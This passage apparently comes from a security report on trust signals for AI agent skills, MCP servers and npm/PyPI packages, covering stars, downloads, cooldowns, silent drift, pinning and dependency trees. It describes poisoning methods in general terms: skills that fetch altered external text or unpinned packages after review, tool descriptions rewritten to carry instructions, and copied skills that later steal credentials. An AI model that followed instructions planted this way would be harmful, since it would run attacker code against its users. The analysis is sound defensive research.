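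Most of this is probably copying rather than fraud. Li and colleagues compared the text and scripts of the skills on ClawHub and found 2,538 groups of near-identical ones. About a fifth of the groups included copies by different authors. A copy can contain exactly the same instructions as the original but come from a publisher with an entirely different history. Removing a malicious skill from a registry also doesn't remove its copies. Jia and colleagues found copies of clawhub1, a known malicious skill, in an unrelated developer's repository. A rating therefore has to be tied to a particular repository, folder and version, and ideally to a hash of the content. The hash would also let a registry recognise identical copies.

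Publisher names can mislead too. In scope squatting, someone registers a publisher name that users will associate with a well-known company, often before the company joins the registry. A skill under that name looks official even though its publisher has no connection with the company. The official MCP registry's identity check makes this harder, but a lookalike domain costs only a few dollars, and users still have to know the company's real domain.

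Li and colleagues measured publisher experience crudely, by whether a ClawHub author had published at least three skills. They compared 22,301 skills that contain scripts, adjusting for code size, number of dependencies, programming language and whether there was an installer. Skills by experienced authors had 0.79 times the odds of being flagged by the team's scanner for a flaw in their code (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.87). If the scanner flagged 4% of skills by other authors, it would flag about 3.2% of similar skills by experienced ones. The difference is small, and some of it may come from false alarms, since manual review confirmed only 315 of 848 flagged skills.

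On npm, Zahan and colleagues treated owning many packages as a warning sign, while on ClawHub, owning several skills is associated with slightly better code. Both can be true, because a prolific publisher is likely to have more practice and is also a more valuable target for account takeover. Neither result helps much against publishers who are themselves malicious. For example, the ClawHub account hightower6eu had 314 malicious skills, so its skill count would have made it look like a very experienced author.

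### What GitHub stars predict

GitHub stars are the most visible popularity signal for MCP servers, most of which have a GitHub repository. Kraishan tested this signal on the official MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Kraishan was able to download and scan source code for 14,353 of them, using up to 40 files per repository. The scanner reported at least one high-severity weakness in 11.1% of these servers.

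Kraishan then fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates how several characteristics together affect the odds of an outcome. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The model is

ln(odds of a high-severity finding) = β₀ + β₁ ln(1 + stars) + β₂ ln(1 + files) + β₃ ln(1 + age) + β₄ maintained + β₅ archived + β₆ licence,

where the last three are yes-or-no characteristics. Logarithms are useful here because some servers have thousands of stars and many have none. Raising e to the power of each β gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when that term goes up by one.

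| Characteristic | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stars (log) | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Files (log) | 1.94 | 1.81 to 2.09 |
| Repository age (log) | 1.38 | 1.29 to 1.48 |
| Updated in the last 180 days | 1.22 | 0.89 to 1.68 |
| Archived by its owner | 1.52 | 1.05 to 2.21 |
| Has a licence | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.19 |

Popularity looks quite protective at first. For a server with 1,000 stars, the stars term is ln 1001, or about 6.9, so its odds of a high-severity finding are 0.78^6.9 ≈ 0.18 times those of a server with no stars. If the server with no stars had an 11% chance of such a finding, the one with 1,000 stars would have about a 2% chance.

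This holds only if the two servers have the same age and the same amount of code, and popular servers tend to be larger. Suppose the server with 1,000 stars has 39 files and the one without stars has 2. The difference in the files term is ln(40/3), or about 2.6, and 1.94^2.6 is about 5.6, which cancels the factor of 0.18 completely. The two servers are equally likely to have a high-severity finding. (Part of the effect of size is mechanical, because a scanner has more chances to find something, or to raise a false alarm, in 39 files than in 2.)

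This helps explain a result that seems to contradict the regression. The rank correlation between stars and the number of findings is 0.008, indistinguishable from zero. A rank correlation doesn't adjust for other variables, so the benefit of popularity and the effect of size can offset each other. It also measures only whether one quantity steadily rises or falls with the other, and these data show no steady trend. When Kraishan divided the servers into ten equal groups by popularity, high-severity findings were most common in the second-least popular group, at 18.6%. They then became less common, rose again in the eighth and ninth groups, and reached their lowest level, 7.5%, in the most popular group.

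Kraishan suggests that servers in the second group are visible enough for people to use them but not enough for anyone to review them. This is hard to reconcile with the census's count of 7,156 servers with no stars. If most of these are among the 14,353 scanned, the lowest four groups consist almost entirely of servers with no stars, and popularity can't explain any difference between them. The low rate in the top group is more believable, but the median server has a single star, so a user choosing among ordinary servers will rarely find one that popular.

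Even with all six characteristics, the model is of little use for predicting a particular server's weaknesses. Its pseudo-R², which measures how much better it fits than a model that gives every server the same probability, is 0.050, where 0 means no improvement. A rating based on stars, freshness and a licence would therefore explain very little about a server's weaknesses.

These weaknesses are coding and configuration mistakes. Of the 1,599 servers with a high-severity finding, 1,373 were flagged for being open to the network without authentication, so the regression mostly predicts that one mistake. It doesn't measure whether a publisher is malicious. The census also leaves out the third of the registry that had no code to scan. That third includes closed-source remote servers, for which popularity may be one of the few signals available.

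### Malicious skills with millions of downloads

Download counts have been a worse guide to whether a tool is malicious. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports findings that the security company Zenity Labs released in August 2026. Attackers copied existing skills and later added code that steals credentials. Zenity found dozens of dangerous variants with millions of installs in total, and one family of related skills had 1.7 million downloads.

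If a copied skill is harmless at first, it can collect downloads and perhaps good reviews like any other useful skill. Its download count then shows how many people installed the earlier version, not whether the code the attacker added afterwards is safe.

A large download count also doesn't have to mean many users. Download counters typically record requests for a file. A company that rebuilds its software fifty times a day may download the same component fifty times, and an agent that starts each task in a fresh environment may download it again for each task. Publishers can request their own files, and a script that makes one request per second reaches 1.7 million in about twenty days. A registry can filter out repeated requests from one address, but an attacker can spread them over many addresses. This is not evidence that the attackers in Zenity's report inflated their numbers, but the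 number of victims could be anywhere below 1.7 million.

GitHub stars are a little harder to fake than downloads because each requires an account, but accounts are free. Any popularity signal becomes less reliable once publishers know that agents or marketplaces use it to choose tools, because inflating it then brings in more installs.

Like OpenSSF's criticality score, a tool's usage count, if it hasn't been inflated, roughly indicates how large the total loss could be, so registries have good reason to review popular tools first and most often. For a user deciding whether to install a tool, the count mostly indicates how many other users would also be affected if something went wrong.

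### Upkeep, and files that need none

Scorecard's Maintained check measures recent activity in a repository. Tsakpinis, Ergüleç and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard*, write out the calculation as

score = min(10, 10 × (commits + issue activity) / (90 / 7)),

rounded to a whole number. Both counts cover the last 90 days, and issue activity includes only issues and comments by the project's own team. The divisor is the number of weeks in 90 days, about 12.9, so one commit a week is enough for a perfect score. Six commits and nothing else would earn a 5. Thirteen commits on a single afternoon, followed by almost three months of silence, would earn a 10. Archived repositories and those younger than 90 days get zero.

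An earlier analysis cited by Tsakpinis and colleagues found that 75.9% of PyPI packages scored zero. A gate that rejected every package with a zero would block about three quarters of PyPI, including many small libraries that work fine. The rule on young repositories also gives an agent skill whose repository was created last month the same zero as one abandoned in 2021, although the two carry very different risks.

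On npm, the Maintained check was among the Scorecard results most strongly associated with vulnerabilities, but recent maintenance made no reliable difference in Kraishan's census of MCP servers. One likely reason is that the census had few neglected servers to compare with. The registry was eleven months old, and the median repository had been updated 16 days before the census. The signal may become more useful as today's servers age.

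For now, signs that code has fallen behind seem more informative than the date of the last change. In the census, the scanner reported high-severity weaknesses in 44.2% of servers that listed SSE, an outdated way of connecting to remote MCP servers, and in 12.3% of those that listed its replacement, streamable HTTP. Only 308 servers still listed SSE, but the gap is far larger than any difference between recently updated and neglected repositories. Recent activity can also be misleading on ClawHub, where Li and colleagues found that authors often release new versions of a skill without replacing its vulnerable dependencies.

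On ClawHub, 55.7% of skills consist purely of text, such as instructions for writing meeting minutes or checking a contract. A skill like this can be finished in a way that software rarely is, because it has no dependencies that might turn out to be vulnerable. Inactivity is even mildly reassuring, since a file that hasn't changed can't have gained a malicious instruction since its last review. A low Maintained score would therefore penalise the skill without good reason.

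But some skill texts depend on things that change. Jia and colleagues found that 22.25% of skills rely on an external service, and the instructions may also name a package to install or a web page to read. Suppose a skill from 2026 tells the agent to download a template from a small company's website. By 2029 the company may have closed and somebody else may own the domain, as probably happened with the maintainer's address in the node-ipc case. The skill's text would be unchanged, but an agent following it would download whatever the new owner had put there. A useful upkeep check for skills would find out whether the addresses, packages and accounts mentioned in the text still exist and whether they have changed hands.

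## Release frequency, release age and changes after review

The release dates of a package are public, and npm and PyPI record them when a file arrives, so a publisher can't easily fake them. Security tools use these dates to look for a sudden release after a long silence, a burst of releases from one account, or a release so new that few people can have examined it. All of this is simple to calculate. For a package with releases at times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ,

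silence = tₙ − tₙ₋₁ and age = now − tₙ,

and the size of a burst is the number of releases, or of new packages, that one account publishes within a fixed period such as an hour.

### Long silences and sudden bursts

The node-ipc compromise would have stood out on all of these measures, because a long-dormant account published three versions within a minute after the package had gone a long time without a release.

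However, whether a long gap between releases is a useful warning also depends on how many harmless releases follow such gaps. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, lists the takeover of dormant packages as one way that attackers get in, but doesn't give a figure for how often a release after a long gap is malicious, which is probably very rare. The 2021 study of weak links in npm found about 957,000 packages that had not changed in two years. If one percent of them got a new release in the following year (an invented figure), there would be about 26 such releases a day, presumably almost all from owners making ordinary fixes.

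A gate can reduce these false alarms by also checking for other breaks with the package's history, such as the unfamiliar publishing account in the node-ipc case. pnpm, an alternative package manager for npm packages, offers a similar check in its optional `no-downgrade` policy. According to pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*, the policy blocks a version with weaker evidence of its origin than earlier versions had.

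Bursts are also often harmless. Large projects release many related packages together, and the update bot Renovate has a setting for packages that come out shortly after the main one. In the official MCP registry, Kraishan found a few servers that publish many versions a day and one that had published 1,159 versions. Automated release systems are the most likely explanation. A burst of new tools from a new account seems more suspicious than a burst of versions of one tool, but there is little evidence on how well either predicts harm.

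The evidence on release age is better, because people have recorded how long malicious releases stayed available.

### How a cooldown works

A cooldown is a rule that blocks releases younger than a set number of days. Suppose version 2.1 of `weather-client` is nine days old and version 2.2 is two days old. With a seven-day cooldown, the package manager ignores 2.2 and installs 2.1. Five days later it would accept 2.2, unless the registry had removed it by then. npm and pnpm apply the rule to transitive dependencies too. If no version is old enough, npm stops with an error.

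The main JavaScript and Python package managers all gained this feature between September 2025 and April 2026.

| Package manager | Setting for seven days | Default | Available since |
|---|---|---|---|
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge: 10080` (minutes) | one day | September 2025 |
| uv | `exclude-newer = "1 week"` | none | December 2025 |
| npm | `min-release-age=7` | none | February 2026 |
| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to=P7D` | none | April 2026 |

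Users of tools other than pnpm therefore get no protection unless they know the setting exists. Nesbitt counted at least fourteen names for it across all tools, which makes mistakes likely. The developers of the build tool Nx noted after a compromise that an old version of pnpm ignored the setting without warning. Nesbitt's *Package Manager Trends* (2026) adds that npm 12 and pnpm 12 now report an error if they don't recognise a setting.

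A cooldown in a project's settings is also easy to bypass by accident, because it doesn't apply to commands run outside the project. A company can avoid this by putting the rule in a proxy, a server through which all downloads pass. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a proxy that refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days. The ones Jurković looked at were normal releases of popular packages. GitHub has since released a commercial tool of this kind. It checks npm packages against a company's policy and can block known malware as well as new versions (Zorz, 2026, *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*). This kind of control is particularly useful with agents, which may run an install command from any folder.

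The date the rule uses also matters. According to documentation from Astral, the company that develops uv, the tool checks when each file reached the registry rather than when the version first came out. The two dates can differ because PyPI lets publishers add files to an existing release. An attacker with a stolen account could have added a malicious file to a release that seemed old and safe. SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days. No confirmed attack on PyPI had used this method before the change.

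The release date is a bigger problem for skills, because people often install them straight from GitHub. uv's cooldown doesn't cover anything that comes from a Git repository. Git records when somebody made a change, which can be long before the change became public. Nesbitt describes how Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, relies on such a date for GitHub Actions, the building blocks of GitHub workflows. A version prepared 100 days ago and released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day cooldown. A cooldown for skills would need a registry or the harness to record when it first detected each version.

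Cooldowns are easier to apply to local MCP servers. If a harness starts one with `uvx`, the user's uv cooldown on that machine can cover it.

### How long malicious releases stay available

How well a cooldown works depends on how quickly others find the malware. If T is the time from the publication of a malicious release to its removal, a cooldown of d days protects against the share

F(d) = P(T ≤ d)

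of such releases.

The best-known estimate of F comes from a November 2025 blog post by the security engineer William Woodruff, who examined ten prominent supply-chain attacks from 2024 and 2025. Eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week, so F(7) was 0.8. A 14-day cooldown would have stopped all but one, according to InfoQ's *Pip 26.1 Ships Dependency Cooldowns and Experimental Lockfile Support* (2026). The exception was presumably the xz-utils backdoor.

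Woodruff acknowledged that ten attacks is a very small sample. Even if it were random, the true value of F(7) could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.94. It isn't random, because it consists of attacks that became famous and can't include any that nobody has discovered. Articles on cooldowns often repeat the figure of eight in ten, but nearly all of them rely on the same ten attacks, so they add little independent evidence.

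Reports from 2026 suggest that detection usually takes much less than a week. *patch fast let it bake*, a blog post, reports that when axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests, was compromised, the malicious release was available for about three hours, and the security company Socket flagged it about six minutes after publication. Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* concludes that even a one-day delay would have blocked the spread of the malicious versions. The Python Software Foundation's security developer writes in *pip v26.1 adds support for "Relative Dependency Cooldowns"* that the Python Package Index removes the vast majority of malware within hours. These reports also cover only malware that somebody found, but they make pnpm's default delay of one day look reasonable. The code editor VS Code waits only two hours before it updates extensions automatically, which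 would have been too short to avoid an attack like the one on axios.

No cooldown of practical length helps against a patient attacker. InfoQ mentions a backdoor in WordPress plugins that lay dormant for eight months before activating on 400,000 sites. The attacker behind the xz-utils backdoor spent two years gaining the maintainers' trust.

### Does somebody else have to get hacked first?

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (April 2026), Paterson objects that cooldowns work only because other people don't use them. People who install a release immediately act as unpaid testers. If the release is malicious, they get hacked, the registry removes it, and everybody with a cooldown is safe. Paterson doubts that a whole community can adopt cooldowns as good practice, since somebody always has to go first.

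*on dependency cooldowns* (2025) makes a related objection to Woodruff's numbers. Woodruff measured how long attacks lasted when most people installed releases immediately, so the numbers don't show how long attacks would last if cooldowns were standard. If victims discover the malware, it would just be discovered later if everyone waited.

Woodruff replied that people with cooldowns rely mostly on security companies, which scan new releases and have a financial interest in finding malware first. Woodruff also considers universal adoption unrealistic, because some people will always want the newest version (Brockmeier, 2026, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*). The axios case supports the point about security companies, because a warning after six minutes almost certainly came from an automated scan, which would work just as well if nobody had installed the release. The free-rider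 objection therefore seems mostly wrong as a prediction for npm and PyPI, though some people will still install a malicious release before the registry removes it.

Paterson instead proposes an upload queue, in which the registry would accept a release, show it to scanners and volunteers, notify the maintainers and make it generally available only after a few days. This would protect even people who have never heard of cooldowns. It would also make a stolen password less useful, because the maintainers would have time to notice a release they didn't make. Woodruff agreed that a queue would be better but thought it would be hard to take away instant publication now that developers expect it. Some of Brockmeier's readers pointed out that a queue would delay urgent fixes, and that developers who maintain several packages that depend on one another would have to wait for each in turn.

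Paterson thinks the case for a queue is even stronger for agent skills, and uses one in Soapstones, a shared collection of instructions that agents write for one another. Moderators check each upload for attacks, and the agent's owner checks it for any password or API key the agent may have included. If OpenClaw's account of its review process is right, ClawHub also has a kind of queue, but a very short one that ends when the scanners and the AI reviewer finish.

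Woodruff's reply is less convincing for agent tools, because the scanners are worse. VirusTotal and SkillSpector each missed many of the skills that ClawHub's reviewer judged malicious. The skills in Zenity Labs' report had millions of installs, which suggests that scanners didn't catch them within hours. F(7) for skills is unknown and probably well below 0.8. A cooldown still has little downside, but a week without complaints is weaker evidence that a skill is safe than it is for an npm package.

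### When the new release is the fix

In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) warn that old releases are dangerous because their vulnerabilities may already be public. They cite a 2015 study in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues as up-to-date ones. YUL, their check for coding agents, therefore requires the latest release, and they criticize cooldowns for keeping projects on outdated releases longer.

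The two rules can contradict each other. On 28 April 2026, the developer Simon Willison tried pip's new cooldown on his Python package LLM, which had a three-day-old release. With a four-day cooldown, pip chose an older version, and with a seven-day cooldown it would have done the same until early May. YUL would have blocked an agent from pinning the project to that older version and told it to use the new one, so an agent under both rules could not have pinned the project to either version.

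The agent could get around this by declaring a range, such as any version from 0.30 upwards. YUL would accept the range because it includes the latest release, but the cooldown would make pip install the older version. The project would pass both checks and still run on the outdated release that YUL is meant to prevent. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a range can lead to a version older than the latest.

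Whether it would have been better to wait depends on what the new release contained. If it only added features, the older version was no less secure, and a few days' delay cost nothing in security. If it closed a known hole, each day of waiting left the hole open. A rule can separate these cases with an exception for security fixes:

accept a release if it is at least seven days old, or if it fixes a flaw that a published advisory describes in the version now in use.

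If an advisory on 28 April had named the new version of LLM as the fix for the older one, the exception would have applied, and the cooldown and YUL would both have led to the new release. Without an advisory, the choice of version would have depended on the cooldown.

Several tools already work roughly like this. Since July 2026, Dependabot has by default waited three days before proposing a new version, but it proposes security updates immediately (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts the cooldown if the version in use has an advisory. npm is stricter. According to its documentation, if a patched version is too new, `npm audit fix` keeps the vulnerable version, warns the user and exits with an error code. The user then has to add the package to a list of exceptions. A person who reads the warning can do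 that in a minute, but an agent might ignore the warning or add the exception without checking anything.

The exception has two weaknesses. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and one of Brockmeier's readers noted that language models make it much easier to spot such a fix and write an attack based on it. Another reader warned that anybody can request a CVE, so an attacker might invent a flaw to get a malicious release past the cooldown. Reporting an invented flaw would draw attention to the release, which most attackers want to avoid. A gate could also require an advisory from a database with human review.

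Agent tools will rarely benefit from the exception until they have their own advisories. An advisory names a package and the affected versions, which is difficult for skills because many share a name or lose their version number when copied.

### What changed in the MCP registry

A cooldown relies on a version staying the same after release and on each update being a new version with a new date. Kraishan's census of the official MCP registry shows how much a server can change under the same name. Of the 21,643 servers, 8,900 had published more than one version. Kraishan checked 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions for differences in the description, packages and remote addresses.

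| Change | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

Altogether, 51.1% of the servers changed what they advertise, and 40.6% showed silent drift, in which the name and identifiers stay the same while the meaning or the destination changes. Kraishan counts every rewritten description as silent drift, even if the publisher only corrected a typo. Rewritten descriptions account for about nine in ten of the servers with silent drift, and most of these rewrites are probably harmless.

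The 370 servers that moved to another host are more worrying. A publisher might move a server to change hosting companies, but an attacker who has taken over the publisher's account can move it too. Kraishan expects that most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's harness can distinguish a routine move from an attacker's, and the protocol doesn't notify users who already have the server. A harness that looks up the name again will send its requests, perhaps with a credential, to the new host. A harness that has saved the old address will keep using the old host, which may by then belong to somebody else.

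Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at install time describes a server that had already changed the same day. This overstates the result, because the time is measured from when the server first appears in the registry, and most users install it later. Many publishers probably notice a mistake in their first listing and correct it within hours. Three quarters of the first changes came within 6.5 days, so a seven-day cooldown on new servers would let most of these early corrections happen before anyone installs them. But changes continued after the first one, and the median gap between versions with changes was one day.

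Silent drift was also associated with weaknesses in the code. Among the 6,699 servers with several versions and source code to scan, the odds of a high-severity finding were 2.96 times as high for servers with silent drift as for those without it (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). If 10% of the servers without drift had such a finding, about 25% of those with drift would. The association was stronger than those for stars, licence or recent updates, and a rating tool can measure silent drift from the registry alone.

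This association doesn't show that drift causes weaknesses, and Kraishan suggests that both come from a careless development process. Server size may also explain part of it, since a larger server has more code for the scanner to flag and for the publisher to change, and the comparison doesn't adjust for size. Drift also can't be measured for the 59% of servers that had published only one version.

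The census can't show changes to tool definitions, which are the changes that matter most to an agent. A tool definition contains a tool's name, description and inputs. The registry's format has no field for tool definitions, so none of its 72,606 version records contains any. Since the harness gets them from the server itself, a publisher could rewrite every tool description, or add an instruction to one, without changing the registry entry. Kraishan recovered 69,027 tool definitions from source code, but only as they stood at the time of the census, so there was nothing to compare them with. The true amount of drift must therefore be higher than the census found.

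Kraishan recommends that the registry store a version history of tool definitions, publish the differences between versions and require the user's consent again for a move to another host.

### Where pinning fails

The usual protection against changes after review is pinning, which fixes an installation to one exact version or content hash. This works well for packages. A project can store a lockfile, which lists the exact version and hash of every package in the dependency tree, so that the package manager always installs the files that the team reviewed. Pinning doesn't fix problems already in those files, and the project will miss security fixes until somebody updates the pinned version.

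Pinning a skill's folder may not cover everything the agent uses. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration by the security company SafeDep, in which a skill contains a harmless script that names a package without specifying a version. After the review, the author publishes a malicious version of that package, which the script fetches the next time it runs. The skill's own files have not changed, so the folder's hash still matches.

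*Towards Secure Agent Skills* calls the attack undetectable at review time because no malicious code exists yet. But a reviewer can see that the script doesn't pin its dependency and reject the skill for that reason alone. Scanners such as Kraishan's are also good at finding unpinned dependencies. Pinning the dependency would keep out a later malicious version with almost no burden on an honest author, and a cooldown on the user's machine would at least delay that version.

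Text on a web page is harder to pin than code because it usually has no version number or lockfile. In June 2026, AIR demonstrated a skill that pointed to text outside its own folder, and the text changed after the skill had passed review. An agent that follows such a link treats whatever it finds there as part of the skill. AIR is a vendor describing its own demonstration, so this is evidence that the method can work, not that attackers commonly use it. A harness could store a hash of the page and refuse to continue if the page changes, but ordinary pages change often, for example because of a date or an advertisement. Requiring skill authors to copy the text they need into the skill's folder is safer, because the review and the hash then both cover it. This doesn't help a skill that needs live information, such as exchange rates or the weather.

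A plugin marketplace can review one commit, a saved state of a repository that Git identifies by a hash, and pin the plugin to that commit by listing its hash. The pin protects users only if the harness checks that it downloaded that commit. Agents did not do so until September 2026, when developers fixed the flaw known as Plugin4Shell. Before then, a user who saw a pinned commit in the listing could reasonably believe that the plugin couldn't change, but the pin did not guarantee this. A rating tool should therefore give credit for a pin only if the user's version of the harness verifies it.

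Users can't pin the code of a remote MCP server, because it runs on the publisher's machine. They can pin the server's address, which would stop a silent move to another host, and Kraishan suggests that harnesses do this from the first connection. A harness could also store a hash of the tool definitions and ask the user for approval again when they change. This would catch a rewritten description, but not a publisher who leaves the definitions alone and starts copying the user's data somewhere else.

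## Transitive depth and inherited vulnerabilities

A tool that has not changed since its review can still do harm through its transitive dependencies, which run with the same privileges as the tool. Package ratings therefore often treat a deep or large dependency tree as a risk signal.

### What an average npm install trusts

In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) used npm metadata up to April 2018 to work out whom a user trusts by installing a package. They traced all direct and indirect dependencies of 676,539 packages and listed everyone with the right to publish at least one package in each dependency tree. An average package declared only 2.8 direct dependencies, but installing it meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

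An attacker needs to compromise only one of the packages a tool depends on. JavaScript doesn't separate the packages within a program from one another, so a ten-line package for formatting dates can read the same files and use the same network connection as the rest of the program.

Suppose each maintainer has the same probability p of losing control of their account in a given year, and that these events are independent. The probability that at least one of n maintainers does so is

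1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each maintainer carries an independent risk of 0.1% (an invented figure), a package that trusts 39 maintainers has a risk of 1 − 0.999^39, or about 3.8%. The 10,000 most popular packages trusted about 20 maintainers on average, which gives a risk of 2.0%. A package with one maintainer and no dependencies would have a risk of 0.1%.

The formula assumes that maintainers' accounts are compromised independently, but a worm that steals publishing credentials from one maintainer's machine can use them to reach the next, so accounts tend to be compromised together. This makes a compromise somewhere in the tree less likely than the formula predicts, but more damaging when it happens. If all 39 accounts were always compromised together, the risk would be 0.1% again. The probability p also varies between maintainers. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that 20 maintainers could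 together reach more than half of all npm packages, which gives attackers good reason to try harder with those accounts.

Shared dependencies cause another error when a user adds up the risk of several tools. Say an agent has ten tools that each depend on 39 maintainers. If these are 390 different people, the formula gives a risk of 32%. If all ten tools depend on the same 39 people, the formula still gives 3.8%, but one stolen account could then compromise all ten tools at once. Rating each tool separately can't distinguish these cases. The harness could, because it has a list of everything the user has installed.

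MCP servers share many libraries. Guo and colleagues found that 93% of the 8,060 servers they examined in 2025 were written in JavaScript or Python, often with the same few libraries for web requests and checking inputs. They warn that a flaw in one popular library could spread to thousands of servers. Their example is the Spring framework, which Java servers overwhelmingly use, but a flaw in Spring would affect few of the servers they examined because only 126 were written in Java.

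Large dependency trees also went with more vulnerabilities on npm, where the number of packages that a package trusts had a correlation of 0.495 with the number of known vulnerabilities affecting it. This was almost inevitable, because each extra dependency adds its own vulnerabilities to the total. The correlation doesn't show that people who use many dependencies write worse code, or that their packages are more likely to turn malicious.

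### Depth, count and amplification

People often use "depth" loosely for the size of a dependency tree, but a tree has at least three measurements. Depth is the number of steps from the package to its most distant dependency. The count is the number of different packages in the tree. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, defines amplification as

amplification = transitive dependencies / max(direct dependencies, 1),

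where the direct dependencies are the ones that the package itself declares. If `weather-client` declares three packages and these bring in twelve more, the count is 15 and the amplification is 4. The depth could be anything from 2, if the three packages need nothing beyond those twelve, to 13, if the twelve form a single chain.

Arafat measured 50 popular projects in each of ten registries. Three of them show how little amplification has to do with the count.

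| Registry | Mean direct dependencies | Mean transitive dependencies | Mean total | Mean amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven (Java) | 5.4 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 24.70 |
| npm | 30.9 | 52.8 | 83.7 | 4.32 |
| PyPI | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 1.50 |

The last column averages the ratios of individual projects, so it differs from the ratio of the two means. The Maven and npm projects rely on about the same number of packages, yet amplification is almost six times as high on Maven. Arafat concludes that Java projects need more thorough checks of transitive dependencies than people assumed. That seems right if developers check only the dependencies they declared, because a Java developer would miss a larger part of the tree. Higher amplification doesn't mean that the tree is more dangerous, though. The npm figures also include development tools, which people who only install the package don't get.

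Depth mostly affects how quickly a fix arrives. Suppose `weather-client` depends on A, A depends on B, and B depends on C, which has a flaw. If B allows any compatible version of C, the next fresh installation picks up the fix. If B requires one exact version, the fix doesn't arrive until B's maintainer releases an update, and if A requires an exact version of B, A's maintainer has to release one too. *Demystifying the Vulnerability Propagation and Its Evolution via Dependency Trees*, a 2022 study of npm, found that nearly 90% of the paths from a package to a vulnerable dependency had more than three steps. However, for 79% of the affected package versions, all of these paths went through at most three direct dependencies, so a developer can often remove every vulnerable path by replacing those few.

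### Finding dependencies in prose

A skill has no equivalent of npm's `package.json`, the file in which a package declares its dependencies. Jia and colleagues found that 99.55% of 1.43 million skills begin with a block of structured information, usually a name and a description, but only 1.40% include a field for dependencies in it. Yet 36.60% of skills have dependencies, which the author may mention in the instructions or in a script.

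Jia and colleagues built a tool called SkillDepAnalyzer to recover these dependencies. It reads a skill's structured block, instructions and scripts, and collects everything that might be a dependency. It treats an installation command such as `npm install axios` as sufficient evidence. If the text only mentions a package, the tool adds it to the dependency graph only when the registry has a package of exactly that name and the context suggests the skill needs it. Otherwise, it keeps the mention as a note. It identifies other skills by repository and path where possible, because many skills share a name. It then repeats the procedure for each skill it found and looks up each package's dependencies.

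To test SkillDepAnalyzer, two researchers separately listed the dependencies of 500 skills by hand. The tool found 98% of them, and 92% of what it reported was correct, for an F1 score (a combined measure of both) of 0.95. The best conventional tool scored 0.58 on packages and couldn't detect dependencies on other skills or services. SkillDepAnalyzer also scored 0.95 on a further 100 skills with several layers of dependencies. However, the team chose test skills for having many dependencies, so the share of false reports may be higher among ordinary skills, most of which have none.

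The tool distinguishes dependencies on packages, other skills and external services such as MCP servers. Among skills, 15.48% depend directly on packages, 8.92% on other skills and 22.25% on external services. Only 0.77% have all three kinds of dependency, so a package scanner would report no dependencies for many skills that have some.

Among skills with dependencies, the median amplification is 0.5, meaning one transitive dependency for every two direct ones. But amplification reaches 23 at the 90th percentile and 130.5 at the 99th.

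Much of this growth comes from reused skills that bring packages with them. Skills get 71.87% of their npm dependencies and 73.33% of their PyPI dependencies through other skills. The axios library is an extreme case, since 3,413 skills depend on it but only 68 name it themselves. The malicious axios release was available for only about three hours, so few of these skills can have fetched it. But many of the instructions Jia and colleagues examined didn't specify a version, and an agent that followed one of them during those hours could have installed the malicious release.

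Reading only the top-level skill misses less when the danger is a malicious skill. The researchers found 194 skills linked to a publicly reported malicious skill, and only 26 of these were linked solely through a dependency.

### Three declared skills, 1,938 components

The skill `windows-95-web-designer` declares three other skills and no packages. Jia and colleagues followed its references and arrived at 1,938 components, of which 1,754 are packages. Its total amplification is therefore

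(1,938 − 3) / 3 = 645.

The skill declares no packages, so the formula for packages alone divides by 1 and gives an amplification of 1,754, the highest in the study. If its author declared ten of the 1,754 packages, the amplification would fall to 1,744 / 10, or about 174, even though an agent using the skill would depend on the same code.

The formula for maintainers is no more reliable here. With a 0.1% risk for each of 1,938 components, it gives an 86% chance that at least one is compromised. That figure isn't credible, because many components probably share maintainers and most may never reach the user's machine. A skill's dependencies, unlike a package's, aren't installed automatically, so the agent or the user has to fetch them. Jia and colleagues also count optional dependencies, so 1,938 is the most components the skill could bring in, and a typical task might need five.

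A depth figure can be meaningless for skills, because they often refer to each other in circles. Of the skills with dependencies, 30.41% have at least one such cycle in their graph. In one collection of 140 skills about storing Bitcoin, every skill leads to all the others, directly or through other skills. If skill A refers to B and B refers to A, the path has no end, so SkillDepAnalyzer records the skills it has visited and stops when it meets one again. The depth it would report then depends on where it started. It makes more sense to review such a collection as a single tool, since an agent that begins with one skill may end up using any of the others.

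Skill dependencies are also highly concentrated. On a scale where 0 means that all skills are reused equally often and 1 means that a single skill gets all the reuse, skills score 0.925 and the packages they use score 0.944. npm scored 0.87 in an earlier study. Checking a few heavily reused skills and packages would therefore protect many users, which helps a registry with limited time for reviews.

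### Inherited vulnerabilities on npm

An inherited vulnerability is a known flaw in a dependency. In *Original Sin of npm* (2026), Robinson, Ikram and colleagues examined 1.08 million npm packages and found that 21.60% had at least one inherited vulnerability. Half of the 2.15 million cases came from 23 CVEs. The most common CVE affected 24,882 packages, which had an average of 812 dependencies each. A package may therefore have a high CVE count mainly because its dependency tree is large and includes a few very popular libraries.

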